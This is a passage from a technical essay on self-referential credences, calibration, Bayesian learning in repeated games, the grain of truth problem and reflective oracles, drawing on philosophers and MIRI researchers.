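The reverse case is consistent but strange. Suppose you can do a handstand if and only if your credence that you can is at least 1/2. You can be certain that you will succeed or certain that you will fail, and you will be right either way. Your evidence doesn't favour either belief.

### Incoherence as the rational response

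Michael Caie argued in 2013 that rationality may require an agent to be incoherent about such sentences. He was challenging the usual defence of coherence, that any incoherent set of credences is less accurate than some coherent set, whatever the truth turns out to be. If inaccuracy is measured by squared error, a credence of 0.5 in a false sentence has an error of 0.25. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in an ordinary sentence A and 1 in not-A. Her total error is 1.25 if A is true and 0.25 if it is false. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would reduce these errors to 1.125 and 0.125.

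This fails for B, because changing the credence can change whether B is true:

| Credence in B | Credence in not-B | B is | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | true | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | false | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 |

No coherent pair has an error below 0.5, but the incoherent pair in the last row has an error of 0.25. On Caie's view, an agent should judge credences only by how accurate they would be if it held them, so it should choose the last row.

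Another of Greaves's cases casts doubt on this way of choosing beliefs. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that there is a child in front of her, each of them will come out with probability 1/2. If she is certain that there isn't, they will all come out. If she believes the child is there, her best option is to give each of the ten a credence of 1/2, for a total squared error of 2.5. If she denies it, her total error is only 1, because she can be certain that the other ten will come out. So an agent that adopts whichever beliefs will make it most accurate overall should disbelieve what it plainly sees. Greaves tried several rules for choosing credences, modelled on rival theories of rational action, and found none that handles all such cases well.

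Campbell-Moore also objects that Caie's standard can require negative credences, or different credences in logically equivalent sentences, and that its verdicts depend on how one measures error. She proposes that an agent should evaluate possible credences using its current ones. If it measures error by squared error, a coherent agent then always expects its current credences to be the most accurate. This removes the reason to be incoherent, but it doesn't determine which credence in B the agent should start with.

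Dutch books also fail to single out a credence. If the agent's credence in B is below 1/2, B is true, so a bookmaker who knows the credence buys from the agent, for less than 50 dollars, a ticket that pays 100 dollars if B is true. If the credence is 1/2 or more, B is false, and the bookmaker sells the agent the same ticket for at least 50 dollars. The agent loses at least 50 dollars whatever its credence is. Campbell-Moore concludes that an agent should not bet at the odds given by its credences in a case like this. That seems right, since every credence in B leads to such a loss, so the loss can't show that a particular one is irrational.

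### Giving up sharp credences or exact introspection

The two-case proof assumes that the agent's credence in B either is below 1/2 or isn't. In his dissertation, Caie explores logics in which this need not hold. He argues only that anyone who gives up classical logic because of the liar paradox should also be willing to give it up for statements about an agent's beliefs.

An agent could also have a range of credences instead of a single credence. Bowen (2021) argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment on a sentence like B, and represents this attitude with imprecise credences. If the range runs from 0 to 1, some of the credences in it are below 1/2 and others are not, so there is no definite fact for the agent to be certain of. Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* develops a related theory in which an agent is introspective about what is true of its credences,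 and sentences like B may be neither true nor false. A drawback is that even "B or not-B" may no longer have probability 1.

The remaining option is to let the agent be unsure of its own credences. It can then have a credence of 1/2 in B and also a credence of 1/2 that its credence in B is below 1/2. *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* (Roush 2016) argues that even gross ignorance of one's own credences need not expose an agent to sure loss, contrary to what philosophers have often held. But such ignorance would be a large concession for an ideal agent, and it turns out to be unnecessary.

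### Introspection to any degree of precision

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a coherent agent can know all its credences to any degree of precision, as long as it doesn't have to know them exactly. Their condition is that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

$$a<P(\varphi)<b\;\Longrightarrow\;P\bigl(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\bigr)=1.$$

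The corner marks mean that the agent is referring to the sentence φ. If the agent's credence in φ is 0.3, the agent is certain that this credence lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and the same holds for any narrower interval around 0.3.

Under this condition, the agent's credence in B must be exactly 1/2. If it were 0.4, the agent would be certain that it lies between 0.3 and 0.45, and therefore certain of B. If it were 0.6, the agent would be certain that B is false. At 1/2, every open interval that contains the credence also contains numbers on both sides of 1/2, so the condition never forces the agent to be certain that its credence is below 1/2, or that it isn't.

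The intervals have to be open. A comment on *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* corrects a version in which the condition on the left also allowed P(φ) to equal a or b. With b = 1/2, an agent with credence exactly 1/2 in B would then be certain that its credence was below 1/2.

To show that one assignment of credences can meet the condition for all sentences together, take any coherent assignment P and collect all the coherent assignments Q that describe P correctly in this sense. The aim is to find a P that belongs to its own collection. For B, the collections look like this:

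- If P(B) is below 1/2, Q(B) must be 1.
- If P(B) is above 1/2, Q(B) must be 0.
- If P(B) is exactly 1/2, Q(B) can be anything from 0 to 1.

Only P(B) = 1/2 fits its own description. Exact introspection would require Q(B) = 0 in the last case, and then no value of P(B) would fit. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a suitable P exists for the whole language. Reflective oracles, which let agents predict one another, depend on the same kind of fixed point.

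MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem about arithmetical truth. The theorem rules out a perfect truth predicate in the agent's language, but the language can still contain a symbol for the agent's own probabilities that is accurate to within any margin.

The agent still cannot be certain of its exact credence in B. That credence is exactly 1/2, so B is false. But if the agent were certain of this, it would be certain that B is false, and its credence in B would be 0. It can therefore assign a probability of at most 1/2 to the true statement "My credence in B is exactly 1/2". For each particular number n, it is certain that its credence in B lies within 1/n of 1/2, but it is not certain that this holds for all n. So it fails Gaifman's demand about universal claims.

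The proof also doesn't show how to compute such probabilities, only that they exist, as Yudkowsky says in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. The later theory of logical induction supplies a computable counterpart, in which a logical inductor's price for "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" converges to 50 cents.

### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

An agent that knows its credences can also ask how reliable they are. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which he gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability he gives. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's weather before making the next forecast is certain that he will be calibrated in the long run.

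The theorem covers any infinite selection of days, such as Sundays, days after rain, or days with a forecast near 30 per cent. The decision to include a day may depend only on what the forecaster knows when he makes the forecast. Let $p_n$ be the proportion of the first n selected days on which it rains, and let $\pi_n$ be his average forecast for them. Then, with probability 1 according to the forecaster's own prior,

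$$p_n-\pi_n\to 0.$$

Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the difference between each day's outcome and his forecast has an expected value of zero, whatever has happened so far. The sum of these differences therefore behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. It typically grows no faster than the square root of the number of days, so the average difference shrinks to zero.

Dawid found this disturbing. Suppose that each day the forecaster names a temperature and thinks tomorrow is equally likely to be warmer or cooler than that, and that 80 of the first 100 days turn out warmer. His prior gave less than one chance in a billion to 80 or more such days. Most people would conclude that his guesses are too low and that he should raise them. But he has already used everything he has seen, including those 80 days, to choose today's figure. If he now corrects it, he has two different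 opinions about the same event, which is incoherent.

A coherent forecaster must give probability zero to being permanently miscalibrated, although real forecasters often are miscalibrated. Dawid thought an agent should never give probability zero to something it can't safely ignore, and wrote that his confidence in the universal applicability of coherence was "shaken". He recommended treating one's own prior like a program for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it works and replace when it doesn't. He admitted this is incoherent too, and that nothing guarantees it works better.

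In a comment published with the article, Joseph Kadane replied that the forecaster's prior already specifies how to respond to every possible history, so a run of misses gives him no reason to depart from it. A finite run also doesn't show what the limit will be. This answer works better for an ideal agent than for a person, who may have left out the hypotheses on which the days keep turning out warmer. An agent with a universal prior already has those hypotheses and will shift its weight to them.

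### Sequences on which every forecaster fails

Dawid left open whether some prior might be calibrated on every possible sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none is. In his proof, the probability of rain depends on the forecast. When the forecaster gives rain a 30 per cent chance, it rains with probability 80 per cent, and when he gives it a 90 per cent chance, it rains with probability 10 per cent. The true probability always differs from the forecast, so the forecaster is not calibrated on any forecast he makes infinitely often.

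Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* uses a simpler adversary, who makes it snow on every day when the forecast probability of snow is below 1/2 and on no other day. This applies Putnam's diagonal argument to calibration and turns "it will snow tomorrow" into a version of B.

The results of Dawid and Oakes are compatible because Dawid's theorem measures the probability of bad sequences under the forecaster's own prior, while Oakes chooses the weather knowing the forecaster's method. A prior must give probability zero to the exact sequence that Belot's adversary produces against it, because otherwise its forecasts would converge to the correct bits. A different prior can give the same sequence a high probability, but that prior also gives probability zero to a bad sequence of its own.

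### Belot's charge of immodesty

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that this certainty is a form of arrogance that Bayesianism requires. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) Suppose an agent sees a sequence bit by bit and wants to know whether the 1s will eventually stop. No finite amount of data can settle this. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the agent has seen, some further data would raise its credence that they will stop to at least 1/2 and other data would lower it below 1/2.

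This lets an adversary mislead the agent forever. The adversary shows it 0s until it thinks the 1s have probably stopped, then an irregular string of bits until it thinks they probably haven't, then more 0s, and so on. The agent never settles on an answer, although it initially assigned probability 1 to converging to the truth. Solomonoff's prior, once normalised, is open-minded about this question, because after any data it still gives positive probability to endless 0s and to further coin flips.

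Belot also argues that such failures are typical, in a sense that doesn't depend on anyone's prior. In a game, two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding a finite block of bits. The first player wants the forecaster to be calibrated on the sequence, but the second can always prevent this. On each turn, she follows the adversary's rule until the forecaster's average error exceeds 1/4 on either the days with high forecasts or the days with low ones. Topologists call a set of sequences meagre, or negligibly small, if the second player can always keep the result out of it. Since the sequences on which the forecaster succeeds form a meagre set, Belot thinks a rational agent should at least be allowed to doubt that it will succeed.

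According to *Pride and Probability* (Zaffora Blando 2024), Brian Skyrms had already given one possible reply in 1984. If you ask a Bayesian why she thinks she isn't in the set of measure zero, the answer is that the measure is her degree of belief. This defends her consistency, but Belot was asking whether she should have to be so confident.

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, criticize the topological standard instead. The set of sequences in which the proportion of 1s converges to 1/2 is also meagre, although a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. An agent that took topological size as a guide to probability would have to be nearly certain that a fair coin's frequencies never converge, which is not modest. I find this decisive against using meagreness to measure how likely failure is, but it doesn't show that the agent should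 give failure a probability of exactly zero.

Elga's *Bayesian Humility* offers a way for an agent to avoid assigning probability zero to the possibility that its opinions won't converge to the truth. The convergence theorems assume countable additivity, the rule that for any infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. An agent whose probabilities are only required to add up this way for finite lists can coherently doubt that its opinions will converge. In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) call such credences deceptive and deny that they are modest.

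Zaffora Blando keeps countable additivity and asks how often the conflict arises. For several natural classes of questions that are close enough to being answerable from finite data, the agent converges to the truth on a set of sequences that has probability 1 and is topologically typical. But every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which the agent converges to the truth only on a topologically atypical set.

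A universal prior's confidence is better justified than that of most priors. Because normalised M dominates every computable measure, any set of sequences to which it gives probability zero also has probability zero under every computable source. So if a computable source generates the data, the agent's certainty that it will be calibrated and that it will find out whether the 1s stop is correct with probability 1 under that source. This guarantee doesn't cover Belot's adversary, who needs M's exact forecasts, which no computable source can produce.

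## Predicting other agents of equal power

You can predict what a program will do by running it, unless the program tries to predict you in the same way. Suppose two players write programs to play a game, and each program begins by running the other to find out its move. The first runs a copy of the second, which runs a copy of the first, and so on, so neither ever moves. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter et al., 2024) compares this regress to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by asking what Westley would expect him to think.

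Unlimited computing power wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, because in some games the players' predictions can't all be right.

### Matching pennies

Ann and Bob each turn a penny to heads or tails and reveal it at the same time. Ann wins if the pennies match, and Bob wins if they differ. The table gives Ann's payoff first.

| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
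| **Ann: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose Ann wins a game if her move matches Bob's, and Bob wins if the moves differ. Either player could win by predicting the other's move. They can't both win, so two players who play to win can't both be perfect predictors.

The economist Ken Binmore imagined players who choose decision procedures instead of moves. Each procedure reads a description of the opponent's procedure and returns a move. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that no procedure for matching pennies is a best response to every opposing procedure. If both players had one that always returned a definite move, each move would be the best reply to the other, but no pair of moves in matching pennies has that property. Randomising doesn't help, because there are still too many possible opponents.

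Game theorists usually turn to Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails by a fair toss. Each can know the other's probabilities without being able to profit from them, so a good prediction here means getting the probabilities right, not the result of the toss. But as MIRI's Demski and Garrabrant note, this approach gives the players a description of the world, which a Bayesian agent is supposed to learn.

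### Why AIXI has no hypothesis for a second AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, so a correct hypothesis about a second AIXI would have to be a program that reproduces that agent's behaviour in every situation. No such program exists, because AIXI's behaviour is not computable.

Matching pennies shows why this is hard to fix. Suppose Ann gives positive weight to every computable strategy for Bob, and in each round she plays whichever side she thinks is more likely to win. If her own strategy were computable, Bob could run it and always play the opposite. His strategy would then be computable too, so Ann would learn to predict it and start to win. But Bob wins every round by construction. Ann's strategy is therefore not computable, and she doesn't belong to the class of opponents she considers possible.

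Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

AIXI might still predict a second AIXI well in practice. If the two settle into a simple pattern, such as repeating one action forever, a short program prints that pattern and AIXI will learn it. The bound on its log loss still holds, but without realizability its predictions need not converge to the truth.

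### The grain of truth problem

We could try to replace the computable strategies with a class that does contain the agents who reason about it. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history. Let $\mathcal P$ be a class of strategies and $\mathcal G$ a class of games. From player i's point of view, a game σ together with the other players' strategies forms a single environment, $\sigma_i^\pi$. Let $\xi_i$ be the mixture that expresses her beliefs about this environment, and $\pi^*_{\xi_i}$ a strategy that maximises her expected reward under those beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues say that the classes contain a grain of truth if

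$$\sigma_i^\pi\ll\xi_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi^*_{\xi_i}\in\mathcal P$$

for every player i, every game in $\mathcal G$ and every choice of the other players' strategies from $\mathcal P$.

The symbol ≪ stands for absolute continuity, which here means that any event with positive probability in the real environment also has positive probability under the player's beliefs. This holds if she gives the real environment any positive prior weight. The second condition means that a player who acts optimally on her beliefs is one the others considered possible. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class that meets both conditions.

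Any Nash equilibrium solves the problem trivially. If the class contains only the equilibrium strategies, Ann and Bob are each certain from the start that the other is tossing a fair coin, so neither has anything to learn.

The problem matters because of a theorem about players who do learn. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players who repeat the same game forever. Each knows her own payoffs, sees everyone's moves and plays a best response to her beliefs about the others' strategies. She doesn't have to know the others' payoffs or think that they are rational. If everyone's beliefs satisfy the absolute continuity condition, everyone eventually predicts future play accurately. Since each player is then responding optimally to nearly correct predictions, play approaches an equilibrium. Precisely, for every ε > 0 there is, with probability 1, a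 time after which play is within ε of some ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategy.

Players may remain wrong about situations that never arise. Ann might never make some move because she falsely believes that Bob would punish it. The theorem covers such cases because some equilibrium produces nearly the same course of play.

### A small class that works

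Kalai and Lehrer illustrate their condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs in each round are as follows, again with Ann's first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let $g_t$ be the strategy that cooperates before round $t$ as long as neither player has defected, and otherwise defects. The strategy $g_\infty$ never defects first. Game theorists call these strategies grim triggers. Let the class contain exactly these strategies.

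Once someone has defected, Ann expects Bob to defect forever, so she should defect forever too. Before that, she only has to decide when to defect first. Her best response is therefore a grim trigger whatever her prior is, and so is Bob's.

Suppose each round counts 60 per cent as much as the one before. Cooperating for one more round lowers Ann's payoff in that round by at most 2. If Bob is still cooperating in the next round, she can defect then and get 5, instead of the 1 she would get if she had already defected. That gain of 4 is worth 2.4 to her now. So she expects to do better by cooperating for at least one more round if she thinks the chance that Bob will still be cooperating in the next round is above 5/6.

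Now let both players give $g_\infty$ a weight of 9/10, $g_1$ a weight of 1/20, $g_2$ a weight of 1/40, and so on. In round 1, each gives the other a 92.5 per cent chance of still cooperating in round 2, so both cooperate. Each round of cooperation rules out one more strategy other than $g_\infty$. After ten rounds, each is about 99.99 per cent sure that the other will never defect first, and they cooperate forever. If Ann had instead been almost certain that Bob's strategy was $g_2$, she would have defected in round 1, and both would have defected from round 2 on. This is also an equilibrium, so the prior can determine which equilibrium the players reach.

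Leike and colleagues point out that the class loses its grain of truth if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. With the payoffs above, always cooperating against tit-for-tat yields a total discounted payoff of 7.5, always defecting yields 6.5, and alternating between defection and cooperation yields about 7.8. If Ann is nearly certain that Bob plays tit-for-tat, she should therefore defect in round 1 and cooperate in round 2, which no strategy in the enlarged class does.

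### Why the class of all strategies fails

The class of all strategies, computable or not, contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each strategy positive weight. No other way of forming beliefs can make up for this. Nachbar shows that for any rule for forecasting Bob's next move, some strategy for Bob makes the forecast wrong by at least 1/2 in every round. The proof is Putnam's diagonal argument, except that nothing in it has to be computable.

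Some class of intermediate size might do better, but the simplest candidates for matching pennies fail. Suppose Ann and Bob each give a weight of 1/3 to "always heads", "always tails" and "toss a fair coin". If Bob starts with heads, Ann's probability for another heads rises to 5/6, so she should play heads next. If he starts with tails, she should play tails. None of the three strategies depends on the opponent's moves, so Ann's best response lies outside the class, and so does Bob's.

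Suppose Ann plays heads and Bob plays tails in round 1. Ann now expects tails and plays tails to match it. Bob expects heads and plays tails to avoid matching it, so Ann wins round 2. Bob has now seen Ann play heads and then tails, which rules out both constant strategies, so he becomes certain that she is tossing a fair coin. Both moves are equally good against a fair coin, so Bob has no reason to stop playing tails. He may play tails forever and lose every later round, because Ann also keeps playing tails.

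### Beliefs that are cautious and consistent

Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, shows that such failures are hard to avoid. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise his result, a class of strategies can't meet all of the following conditions at once:

- **Learnability.** Each player learns to predict the other, whichever strategies in the class they use.
- **Caution and symmetry.** The class is closed under simple changes, such as renaming the actions. If it lets Ann use a strategy, it also lets Bob use the one that makes the opposite move every time.
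- **Purity.** For every randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the randomised one gives a probability above some fixed ε.
- **Consistency.** Each player has a best response in the class, or one as close to best as we like.

The result concerns infinitely repeated games with discounting in which players see each other's moves. It holds however patient the players are if the most a player can guarantee with a fixed move is less than what she can always expect when she knows the probabilities of her opponent's moves. In matching pennies, these amounts are 0 and 1/2. Rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games also qualify. In other games, it holds only if the players are impatient and neither has a move that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is such a move and both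 amounts are 1, which is why grim triggers could succeed.

The proof for matching pennies starts with any deterministic strategy s that the class allows Ann. By caution and symmetry, the class allows Bob an "evil twin" of s, which always makes the move that beats it. If Ann used s against its evil twin, she would win nothing. By learnability, she would come to predict Bob's moves and would expect to win at least 1/2 per round by switching. So s can't be a best response to her beliefs. This holds even if Bob never uses the evil twin, because a best response has to stay optimal along every course of play that she considers possible.

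That rules out every deterministic strategy in the class, and therefore every randomised one too. A randomised strategy is optimal only if all the moves it mixes are optimal, and then a deterministic strategy that plays only those moves is also optimal. Purity guarantees that the class contains such a deterministic strategy.

Limits on complexity tend to produce classes of this kind, such as all strategies that remember only the last ten rounds, or all strategies that can be carried out by a program that can toss coins. Beliefs spread over the class can make every strategy in it predictable, but exploiting those predictions requires a strategy more complicated than any in the class. Allowing more complicated strategies makes the best response more complicated too.

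Suppose, for instance, that Ann thinks Bob chooses his moves by tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and Bob thinks the same of Ann. Each estimates the other's bias from past moves and picks the better reply. Their moves therefore depend on the history, so neither is tossing a coin as the other believes. Nachbar comments that it is as though each player were certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

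In matching pennies, players who reason like this end up playing heads about half the time, as in the equilibrium, so an outside observer may not notice anything wrong. But each player forecasts the other's next move at about 50 per cent when it is already determined. In some games with more moves or more players, the frequencies don't settle, and play goes through cycles that an observer would easily spot but the players never do.

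Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that learnability is a stronger condition than convergence to an equilibrium requires, because players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in the class. He shows that this weaker condition is compatible with consistency in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

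### Randomly perturbed payoffs

Nachbar's theorem leaves open whether a cleverly chosen prior or a non-Bayesian way of learning might do better. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) rules out both for a class of games in which the players don't know each other's payoffs.

Two players repeatedly play matching pennies with a small random amount added to every payoff. The amounts are drawn once from a continuous distribution before play begins, and each player learns only her own payoffs. Both players are perfectly rational, with any degree of patience, and may forecast the opponent's moves by any rule based on the moves so far. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of her forecasts does not go to zero. Play also fails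 to come close to a Nash equilibrium.

The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose Ann gets 1.02 for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and 0 otherwise. She is willing to randomise only if both moves have the same expected payoff, which requires her to assign a probability of exactly 1/2.02, or about 0.495, to Bob playing heads. If her forecast is 0.496, she plays heads for certain. Her forecasting rule can't depend on the random payoffs, and there are only countably many histories, so it can produce only countably many forecasts. The probability that randomly drawn payoffs make her indifferent at any of these forecasts is therefore zero.

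So with probability 1, neither player ever randomises. If both forecasts were nearly correct, Ann would be almost sure of Bob's move and would match it, while Bob would be almost sure of hers and would avoid matching it. This is the original contradiction, so at least one forecast is badly wrong in every round.

Patient players could use threats and promises that need no randomisation, and these might sometimes be predictable. Foster and Young address this by showing that if both players learned to predict each other, both would have to randomise in every round for arbitrarily long stretches. Such stretches are again possible only for payoffs that have probability zero. Their theorem covers all two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives each action a positive probability.

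The result is stronger than Nachbar's in that it doesn't restrict the players' priors or learning rules. But it assumes that payoffs can be any real number in an interval and that the forecasting rules can't take them into account.

### A belief that nobody can hold

In 2006, the game theorist Adam Brandenburger and the logician H. Jerome Keisler described a paradox about players' beliefs that involves no learning or choice of moves. Say that Bob *assumes* something if it is the strongest thing he believes, so that all his other beliefs follow from it. Now consider this sentence:

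*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

Let W stand for "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". The sentence then means that Ann believes Bob's assumption is W. Suppose that Ann's beliefs are consistent and that she is right about what she believes.

1. If W is true, Ann believes W. She thinks that W is what Bob assumes, so she believes that his assumption is right. But then she doesn't believe that it is wrong, and W is false.
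2. If W is false, Ann believes that W is false. She thinks that W is what Bob assumes, so she believes that his assumption is wrong. But then W is true.

So Ann can't have the belief described in the sentence. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that every model of two players' beliefs about each other has a hole of this kind. If the players can use the same logical language as the theorist who describes them, they can think about some statements that they can't assume.

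The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox resembles the sentence "My credence in B is below 1/2", but the self-reference passes through a second person. In the results about repeated games, each player can have coherent beliefs and a best response to them, but the beliefs turn out to be inaccurate. In this paradox, the belief itself is impossible, so the players can't avoid the problem by randomising their moves or learning for longer. The theorist has to restrict either the language or the beliefs the model is supposed to include.

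### What a class must give up

Nachbar's theorem implies that in games like matching pennies, we have to drop consistency, learnability, or caution and symmetry. If we drop consistency, each player has to underestimate the other. If we drop learnability, even players who consider every strategy possible may never predict each other. If we drop caution and symmetry, each player's prior has to leave out trivial variants of strategies that it includes. Nachbar objects that the players would then have to be partly coordinated before the first round, when learning was supposed to explain their coordination.

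Giving up purity seems to do the least harm, since randomising is the right way to play matching pennies. The class then needs randomised strategies that no deterministic member can imitate, and reflective oracles provide them. Escaping Foster and Young's result as well requires giving up arbitrary real-valued payoffs, so that players' forecasts can make them exactly indifferent between two moves.

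## Reflective oracles for agents that predict each other

Although the players in matching pennies can't both predict each other's moves, they can both be right about each other's probabilities. They need a shared source of answers about probabilities to do this, and it must work even for questions about someone who is consulting it.

A program with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program but not, in general, another program with the same oracle. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the same problem arises for programs that share a stronger deterministic oracle.

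The solution is an oracle that sometimes answers at random. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced it for one-shot games. A year later, Leike and colleagues used it to solve the grain of truth problem, and Wyeth and colleagues have since extended and corrected that solution.

### Queries about probabilities

The programs in this theory can toss coins and query an oracle O. Each query is a yes-or-no question about whether a program T outputs 1 on input x with probability above p, where p is a fraction between 0 and 1. T may query O too, so its output probabilities can depend on O's answers.

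Suppose for now that T always halts and outputs either 0 or 1. Let $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ be the probability that it outputs 1 on input x when it uses O. The oracle is reflective if it meets these conditions for all such programs, inputs and thresholds:

- If $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)>p$, it always replies yes.
- If $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)<p$, it always replies no.
- If the two are equal, it may reply yes with any probability from 0 to 1.

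Each call uses fresh randomness, so the same query can get different replies.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2. A program can refer to its own code by a standard theorem of computability. The program outputs 0 if the oracle replies yes and 1 if it replies no. If the oracle replies yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

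1. If r is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2. The oracle must then always reply yes, so r is 1.
2. If r is above 1/2, the program outputs 1 with a probability below 1/2. The oracle must then always reply no, so r is 0.
3. If r is 1/2, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the oracle may reply yes half the time.

Only the last case is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this query as if by tossing a fair coin. If the program used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.7, and the program would output 1 with probability 0.3.

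The sentence "My credence in B is below 1/2" had a credence of exactly 1/2 for much the same reason. As with that credence, a program can narrow down another program's output probability by testing successive thresholds, but can never confirm that the probability equals one of them.

A program that copies the oracle's reply, outputting 1 after a yes and 0 after a no, outputs 1 with probability r. Here r can be 0, 1/2 or 1, so there is more than one reflective oracle.

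### Why a reflective oracle exists

Consistency is easy to check for a single program, but the oracle's answers must be consistent for all programs at once, including programs that query it about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

Start with two tables. The first gives the probability of a yes to each query. The second gives a guess e(T) at the probability that each program T outputs 1, where a half-finished run counts as a program too. Then revise both tables as follows:

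- For a query about T with threshold p, the new probability of a yes is 1 if e(T) is above p and 0 if it is below p. If they are equal, it can be anything from 0 to 1.
- If T's next step is an ordinary one, the new e(T) is the old guess for the program that T turns into. If the next step is a coin toss or a query, the new e(T) is the average over the programs T might turn into, weighted by their probabilities. If T has already halted with output 1 or 0, e(T) is 1 or 0.

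A reflective oracle corresponds to a pair of tables that this revision can leave unchanged. For the program that does the opposite, if we leave out its intermediate steps, the revision replaces e with 1 − r. If the pair (r, e) starts at (1, 1), it changes to (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1), and then back to (1, 1). Only r = e = 1/2 can stay the same.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point only if the average of any two permitted revisions is also permitted, so the oracle must be able to randomise. If it had to answer either "always yes" or "always no" at the threshold, the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts would have no fixed point.

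The proof shows that an oracle exists but doesn't construct one. Leike and colleagues found a search that constructs one in the limit. At stage k, the search covers only the first k queries and rounds the probability of a yes for each to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. At stage 3, for example, each of the three queries can have nine values, so there are 729 possible tables of probabilities. The search tests a table by running the programs in those queries for k steps and checking for violations of the consistency conditions. It then tries to extend the table to stage k + 1 while changing the existing entries by at most $2^{-k-1}$. If no extension passes the test, it backtracks.

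Since a reflective oracle exists, its rounded versions pass every test, and the search never runs out of tables. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search backtracks to each stage only finitely many times, and the entries converge. The resulting oracle is therefore limit-computable, although nobody can tell at a given moment whether the search will backtrack again.

### Programs that may never halt

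Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The missing 0.2 is the kind of leak that makes Solomonoff's M a semimeasure. For programs like this, the full definition requires the oracle to have a switching point q such that

$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)\;\le\;q\;\le\;1-\lambda_T^O(0\mid x).$$

The oracle answers yes to every threshold below q and no to every threshold above it, and may randomise at q itself. In the example, q can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. If q is 0.62, the oracle treats the program as if it output 1 with probability 0.62 and 0 with probability 0.38, which assigns 0.12 of the missing 0.2 to output 1 and 0.08 to output 0.

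Another program can find q by repeatedly halving the range. The oracle replies yes to 0.5, no to 0.75 and no to 0.625, so q lies between 0.5 and 0.625. After ten queries, the range is less than 0.001 wide. The second program can also draw a random number between 0 and 1 digit by digit, and output 1 if the number is below q and 0 if it is above. With probability 1, it needs only finitely many digits to determine which, so it halts with probability 1. Its outputs have exactly the completed probabilities.

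This avoids the problem that led Solomonoff and Levin to use semimeasures, because a program can list all programs that use the oracle, and the oracle turns each of them into a proper measure.

Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use an arbitrary reflective oracle to decide which programs halt. If one could, it would work with the limit-computable oracle, and its answers about halting would let us calculate, to within 1/3, that oracle's probability of replying yes to any query. We could then write a program that predicts the oracle's reply to a query about the program itself, and does the opposite. The program would use no randomness, so the oracle would have to give a definite reply about it. A margin of 1/3 is enough to distinguish a definite yes from a definite no, so the oracle's reply would always be wrong.

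### Best responses stay inside the class

A strategy is oracle-computable if a program that uses the reflective oracle can carry it out. The class of such strategies solves the grain of truth problem only if it contains the best responses of players who give every strategy in the class positive probability.

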